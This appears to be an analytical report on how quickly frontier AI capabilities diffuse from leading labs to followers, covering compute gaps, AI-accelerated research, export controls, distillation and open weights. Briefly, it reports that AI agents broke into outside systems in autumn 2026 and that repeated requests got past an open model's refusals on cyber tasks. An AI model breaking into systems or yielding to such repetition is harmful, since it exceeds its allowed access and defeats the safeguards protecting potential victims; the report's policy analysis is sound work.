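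None of the sources can be checked, and Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Some evidence is on the record, however. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a delay to its next AI model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes the slower development to American chip restrictions. Tencent and Alibaba are both much larger than Z.ai and Moonshot, so a shortage of money is an unlikely cause.

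### Turning compute into know-how

Until recently, people had to come up with the research ideas, write the code and interpret the results, so a company couldn't get more research done just by buying more chips. AI models can now do a growing part of this work. A company can run many copies of a model at once, have each propose and test a change to the training method, and then combine the changes that help. Both the models and their experiments run on chips, so a company with more chips can find more new methods.

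In April 2026 Epoch AI called this a wildcard. It thought the gains for frontier companies were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that within a few years these gains could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence of a larger effect. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes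 no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this conclusion. METR used an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

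METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI, and AI's work on research added the other 0.8. METR is very unsure about this split and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If he is right, a follower that can't run as many AI systems to do research will fall further behind each year, even if it keeps up in everything else.

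Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its competitors could use, and that reading about them would help even companies with fewer chips. This is evidence from a company with a great deal of compute that know-how is a barrier, but it isn't very strong, because Anthropic has more to lose from publishing too much than from deleting too much.

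METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also indicates roughly when the change began. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Followers had no way of knowing this at the time.

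### Agents that reproduce published papers

Followers can also use AI agents to do research, and much of the work they need done is getting a method that someone else has described to work, which is easier than inventing one. If an agent could do this reliably, a follower could turn published papers into working know-how for the price of the computing time.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how close AI agents are to reproducing published research. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and picked one central result from each, using the version that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's claim. An agent received the paper, any material released with it and up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU. It then had to install the software, run the experiment and come close enough to the published number. Another AI model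 checked the logs to make sure that the agent had produced the number itself.

| What the paper's authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The bottom row is closest to the situation of a follower that has only a leader's paper. Some of the drop from 41% to 15% probably reflects know-how that is in the code but not in the paper, though the three groups also consist of different papers. People also find this hard. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The papers and the standard for success were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the agents still have room to improve.

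More chips would not have helped the failed attempts, which used an average of 29% of their computing budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents made 48 attempts, used 6% of their budget and reproduced one result. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. That mistake shows a lack of research skill, even when the method is public and the compute is free.

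These results probably understate what agents could do in late 2026, because the test included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The four models tested were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. But the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs. An agent that can reproduce a result with 96 GPU-hours may still be unable to tell why a run of 100,000 GPU-hours has become unstable.

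A follower may be able to improve a rented agent with a little training of its own. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to direct OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which runs on the much larger GPT-5.5. For each task, they removed a results graph from a paper and gave the system one hour on a seventh of an H200 chip to recreate the experiment behind it, scaled down where necessary. A judge model scored each attempt on how faithful and honest the experiment was and how closely the new graph matched the original. They then used these scores to train the Qwen model with a version of GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm.

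The resulting system, Faraday, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks like those it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks that applied AI to other sciences, a field it had not seen. On those unfamiliar tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's alone. The gains are modest, and the judge that scored the tasks was a version of Codex, although the team compared its scores with rankings from 20 human experts. Still, Faraday shows that a small organisation can train some of the research judgement that the best commercial agents lack, and add it to an agent it rents.

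Cheap agents therefore help followers most with methods that are already public. Some are free to download, including DeepSeek's open model, the best overall performer in RECLAIM, so a Chinese developer doesn't need to rent an agent from an American company. As agents improve, more companies should be able to use published methods, and the unwritten skill needed to carry them out should matter less.

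The leaders can also use their best models before anyone else can. The know-how these models produce stays inside the company unless the company publishes it or someone leaks it. Followers' agents would have to rediscover it, and agents did badly when Epoch AI set them to reinvent a recent training method. The leaders also have more chips for running agents and experiments. Even a follower that rents the same model has to pay the leader's price for every token, while the leader pays only for the computing.

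On present evidence, the leaders have the advantage. METR measured a large acceleration inside a frontier company, though with wide uncertainty, while agents failed to reproduce most of the small published experiments they were tested on. That could change quickly, because the agents were held back mostly by basic mistakes, and the stronger agents in RECLAIM already made several of these less often. When the code had been released but the trained model had not, the best agents at least partly reproduced the result in about two thirds of their attempts, compared with about a quarter for the weakest.

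## How fast frontier capabilities spread and what could change it

A follower that wants to match a newly released model has to learn how it works, run experiments, find enough chips and train a model of its own. Its delay is roughly the sum of these steps:

**lag = time to learn what works + time for its own experiments + time to obtain enough compute + time to train**

The lag is the time between the leader's release and the follower's release of an equally capable model. Adding up the time each step takes gives an upper limit on the lag, because a company can do some steps at once, such as running experiments while it waits for more chips. How capabilities spread depends on which step takes longest.

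### When know-how is the slow step

R1 came out 130 days after o1's announcement. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs took less than 12 of those days, on chips it already had. It spent the rest working out the method, testing it, preparing data and finishing the base model. Doubling the number of chips for the final runs would have saved at most six days, while a paper explaining o1 could have saved much more.

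If know-how holds followers back, no company catches up for a while after a breakthrough, and then several do at almost the same time. DeepSeek and Alibaba did announce their first reasoning models within days of each other. Once somebody publishes the method, the lag for everyone else shrinks to little more than the training time, however many chips they have.

Part of the time attributed to learning may be spent waiting for data. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an AI Proem newsletter piece based on conversations in Beijing, relays a claim that a frontier developer might pay about $10 million for a labelled training dataset that the seller cannot resell for one or two months. Chinese developers then reportedly buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. Nobody has confirmed these figures. If they are right, a follower can be "months behind" because of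 a contract, even if its researchers are just as good.

### When compute is the slow step

Now suppose a follower understands a new model completely on the day of its release, but has only a tenth of the compute it needs to train an equal. Two things help while it waits. It acquires more chips, and better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result. If both happen at a steady rate, the wait is

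**years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the follower's compute × yearly reduction in the compute needed)**

As an illustration, if a follower's compute doubles every year while the compute needed to reproduce a given model falls threefold, the gap shrinks sixfold a year. A tenfold gap then closes in ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months. A three-month training run brings the lag to about 18 months.

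| Compute gap | Wait for enough compute | Lag, including a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 18 months |
| 20 times | 20 months | 23 months |

Each doubling of the compute gap between a leader and a follower adds just under five months to the follower's delay. If the gap stays constant, the follower trails every new model by the same length of time. A leaked paper would not change that delay. The first row of the table shows how far behind a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be if distillation cut its compute needs to a quarter.

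### Measured lags

According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. In the standard form of such a model,

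**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the observed scores as closely as possible.

An average of seven months over several years fits the compute explanation, since Epoch AI guesses that the compute gap between the two countries has stayed about the same. The swings around that average are harder to explain by compute. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, read the index's chart at several dates in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). The American lead was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which is the kind of sudden catch-up that know-how would produce.

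Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145 points in July 2025, about two points behind the best American model. The American lead then grew again, to nine points by November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 and the best Chinese models were still at 145. American companies were scaling up reinforcement learning during this period, so compute may explain the new gap, but Chinese companies may also have had no major release ready.

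SemiAnalysis also found that the gap between open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and closed ones widens and narrows in cycles. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. With each new era, open models have taken half as long to match the era's first closed model.

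This is weaker evidence that know-how is the real barrier than it looks, because matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the latest one. By the time followers succeed, the leaders have usually scaled the method up, as they did with reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It said the model was comparable to the best from American companies, according to an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Moonshot's own results partly supported this claim. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

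American and British government testers published a much less favorable assessment a week later. One of their tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a working attack from a given software vulnerability. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

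The two sets of results are compatible. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cyberattacks, long documents or advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks testing single skills. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack of up to 32 steps by itself, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

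AISI warned that this result did not show whether open models could repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. By December, one open model had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's best from June on three new simulated networks, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. A LessWrong commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* pointed out that K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April, exactly six months before K3.1 Pro.

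| Follower | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI's new simulated networks | about 4 |

scaling01 calculated both rows for K3. The shortest lag comes from the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. At the time, work as an agent and short programming problems made up 58% of this index, and these are skills that a developer can easily practise for.

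Other short estimates also depend on the measure. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. A Stanford report cited by Futurism found that the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, but that lead was measured on Arena, which ranks models by how much people like their answers. Users may not notice a difference in ability that matters a great deal on a hard programming task. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that puts Chinese open models four months behind, which is closer to the figures from AISI and Epoch AI.

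### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers see public benchmarks in advance and can train for them. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions to its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for the leader, Fable 5.2. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) describes this drop in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks in general, and gives the example of an older model, Yi, whose score dropped on fresh questions.

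Release dates also understate the lead. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models that summer, and thinks their longer safety testing could add another month to the gap.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how much computation they need to reach the same answer. A model that needs more is worth less to a country with few chips, because the country can run fewer copies of it. On the other hand, AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

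Most published lags measure how long ago the leaders passed the follower's current level. If the leaders have just sped up, the follower will need longer than that to reach the leaders' current level. scaling01 estimated that the leaders had passed the level of Moonshot's K3 about five months earlier. But from the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 predicted that they would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which it put at 161 points on Epoch AI's index. On Moonshot's own faster trend, the company would reach that score on 23 December.

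K3.1 Pro scored 162 points in October, which seems to beat that forecast by two months. However, SCSP's later scores for K3 and Fable 5 are 2.5 and 3 points higher than the ones scaling01 used. If Mythos Preview's score has risen by a similar amount, the target is now about 164, which Moonshot had not reached.

Forecasts of the lag differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how much chips matter. The AI Futures Project, defending its *AI 2027* scenario, expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028 because "it all comes down to compute". After the new American restrictions on chips and distillation, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

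### Reaching a fixed level later

For some purposes, such as helping a criminal with a cyberattack, a model only has to be good enough, so it doesn't matter who is ahead. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

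Some costs have fallen faster still. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. These are the costs of running an existing model. Training one remains much more expensive, but a user who can rent or download a model doesn't have to pay for its training. In AISI's tests, for example, on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28.

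Training a model to a fixed level of capability also gets cheaper as chips improve and training methods need less compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given level, from a performance effect, where every developer gets a better model from the same investment. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and better methods cut this to 10²⁵. Companies with a tenth of the leader's compute can now reach it. But the leader can still use 10²⁶ FLOP, which now achieves what would have taken 10²⁷ before, so it moves ahead to new capabilities.

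Capabilities can therefore spread widely while the leaders keep their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before many others have them. AISI likewise treats the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses. This is less reassuring if one company keeps better methods to itself, because those methods then widen its lead without helping anyone else catch up.

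### Policies that act on compute

Export controls on chips lengthen the time a follower needs to obtain enough compute. If compute is the slow step, doubling the compute gap adds just under five months at the growth rates assumed earlier. If know-how is the slow step, the controls have little effect until using the new method takes a lot of compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips for one good model even when the country is short of them for experiments and for serving customers.

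The main objection is that the delay won't last. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects China to develop its own advanced chips eventually and to reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years". Asia Society argues that the narrowing gap already shows that denying compute doesn't preserve a lead. Anthropic disagrees, and says Chinese developers are close because of talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. The November 2026 rule closes one of those loopholes, but it is too recent to show which view is right.

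Legal thresholds based on training compute determine which models need extra scrutiny, but they don't directly slow anyone down. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses a threshold of 10²⁶. These thresholds work well if only companies with a lot of compute can build dangerous models.

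The objection is that know-how lets capable models slip under it. Epoch AI's data contain a good example:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

The compute figures are estimates, but they differ by more than 80-fold. Grok 3 is above both thresholds and Kimi K2 Thinking is below both, although Kimi K2 Thinking is more capable. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but this helps only if regulators notice the model. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would cover more of these models, but also many small developers. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering the same capabilities.

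### Policies that act on know-how

Better security at the leading companies lengthens the time a follower needs to learn what works. The benefit depends on what a thief could otherwise take. A company that steals notes on a training method can skip the experiments, but it still has to find the chips and train a model. If it steals the weights, it can skip all of these steps, so its lag on that model falls to zero regardless of which step was slowest. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy most of it overnight, and says frontier companies are not on track to keep out a determined state.

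Methods are harder to protect than weights, and Cloutier and colleagues expect every secret to get out eventually. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a company's safety, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show.

A developer can also protect its methods by not publishing them. This hinders followers most when a method is cheap to carry out but hard to find, as with R1-Zero's training. It matters less when only a company with 200,000 chips can use the method. Withholding a method achieves little if another company publishes a similar one, as DeepSeek did after o1. Rich companies would also lose something under a general rule against publishing, since they use poorer companies' ideas, as Meta did with MiniMax's.

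### Distillation and open weights

Limiting distillation would raise both the cost and know-how barriers, because a stronger model's answers replace some experiments and reduce the compute a follower needs. If distillation cuts that compute fourfold and the follower's true compute gap is tenfold, ending distillation would raise the lag in the earlier table from 9 months to 18. This would be one of the largest effects of any policy, but it depends entirely on the fourfold reduction, which is a guess.

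Even SCSP, which favours stronger protection, accepts that benchmark results cannot show how much of a developer's progress is its own and how much came from distillation. Enforcement is also difficult. SCSP describes "transfer stations", services that pass requests to American models and hide who sent them. A company that blocks these services may only drive the customers to a competitor, as happened when Chinese developers turned to Gemini.

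Releasing a model's weights removes more barriers than anything else a developer can do voluntarily. Users get the capability immediately, and other developers get a base model without paying for pre-training. People in the industry told AI Proem that some Chinese companies would rather wait for DeepSeek's next open model than spend months building their own, because waiting often gives a better result. AI Proem doubts that this is the whole story, since Moonshot and Z.ai have clearly done a lot of their own training and engineering.

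AISI worries that a release cannot be undone. Anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. Open models also have benefits, since they let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and do safety research that requires the weights. Restricting them is also difficult in practice because a government can restrict only its own developers. The strongest open models in 2026 come from China, so an American ban would leave K3 as easy to download as before.

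### If American developers slowed down

In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, the heads of several AI companies called for "pacing" the frontier, or deliberately doing AI research below full speed. The obvious worry is that China would catch up. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, published on LessWrong on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current lag is a poor guide to whether it would, because what matters is how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

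They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that depend on the United States. The second group relies on smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. If American progress slows, much of that group should slow too.

Suppose the United States leads China by six months of progress, both countries advance at the same speed, and American developers then slow to half that speed. The part of Chinese progress that depends on the United States would also halve, while the rest would continue as before.

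| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 50% | 24 months |
| 80% | 5 years |

If American companies slowed down, the part of Chinese progress that depends on them might not slow immediately, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing models. The effect also depends on what the American companies slow down. The essay *America First* notes that they could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research nearly as much. That would preserve their lead by depriving followers of new models to distil, but it would give safety researchers less extra time than slowing the research itself.

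Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its lead in compute matters more than its few months' lead in research. He estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese rival. With equally good models, he reckons, the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, the company could match its rival's pace with less than 30% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

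This reasoning assumes that compute is the main barrier and that the chip controls hold. Parrack considers what would happen if the controls failed or if China pooled its companies' chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer would address distillation first, because they think it plausibly has a large influence on Chinese models and is comparatively easy to fix. *America First* proposes measuring how much of each new non-American model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. This would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.
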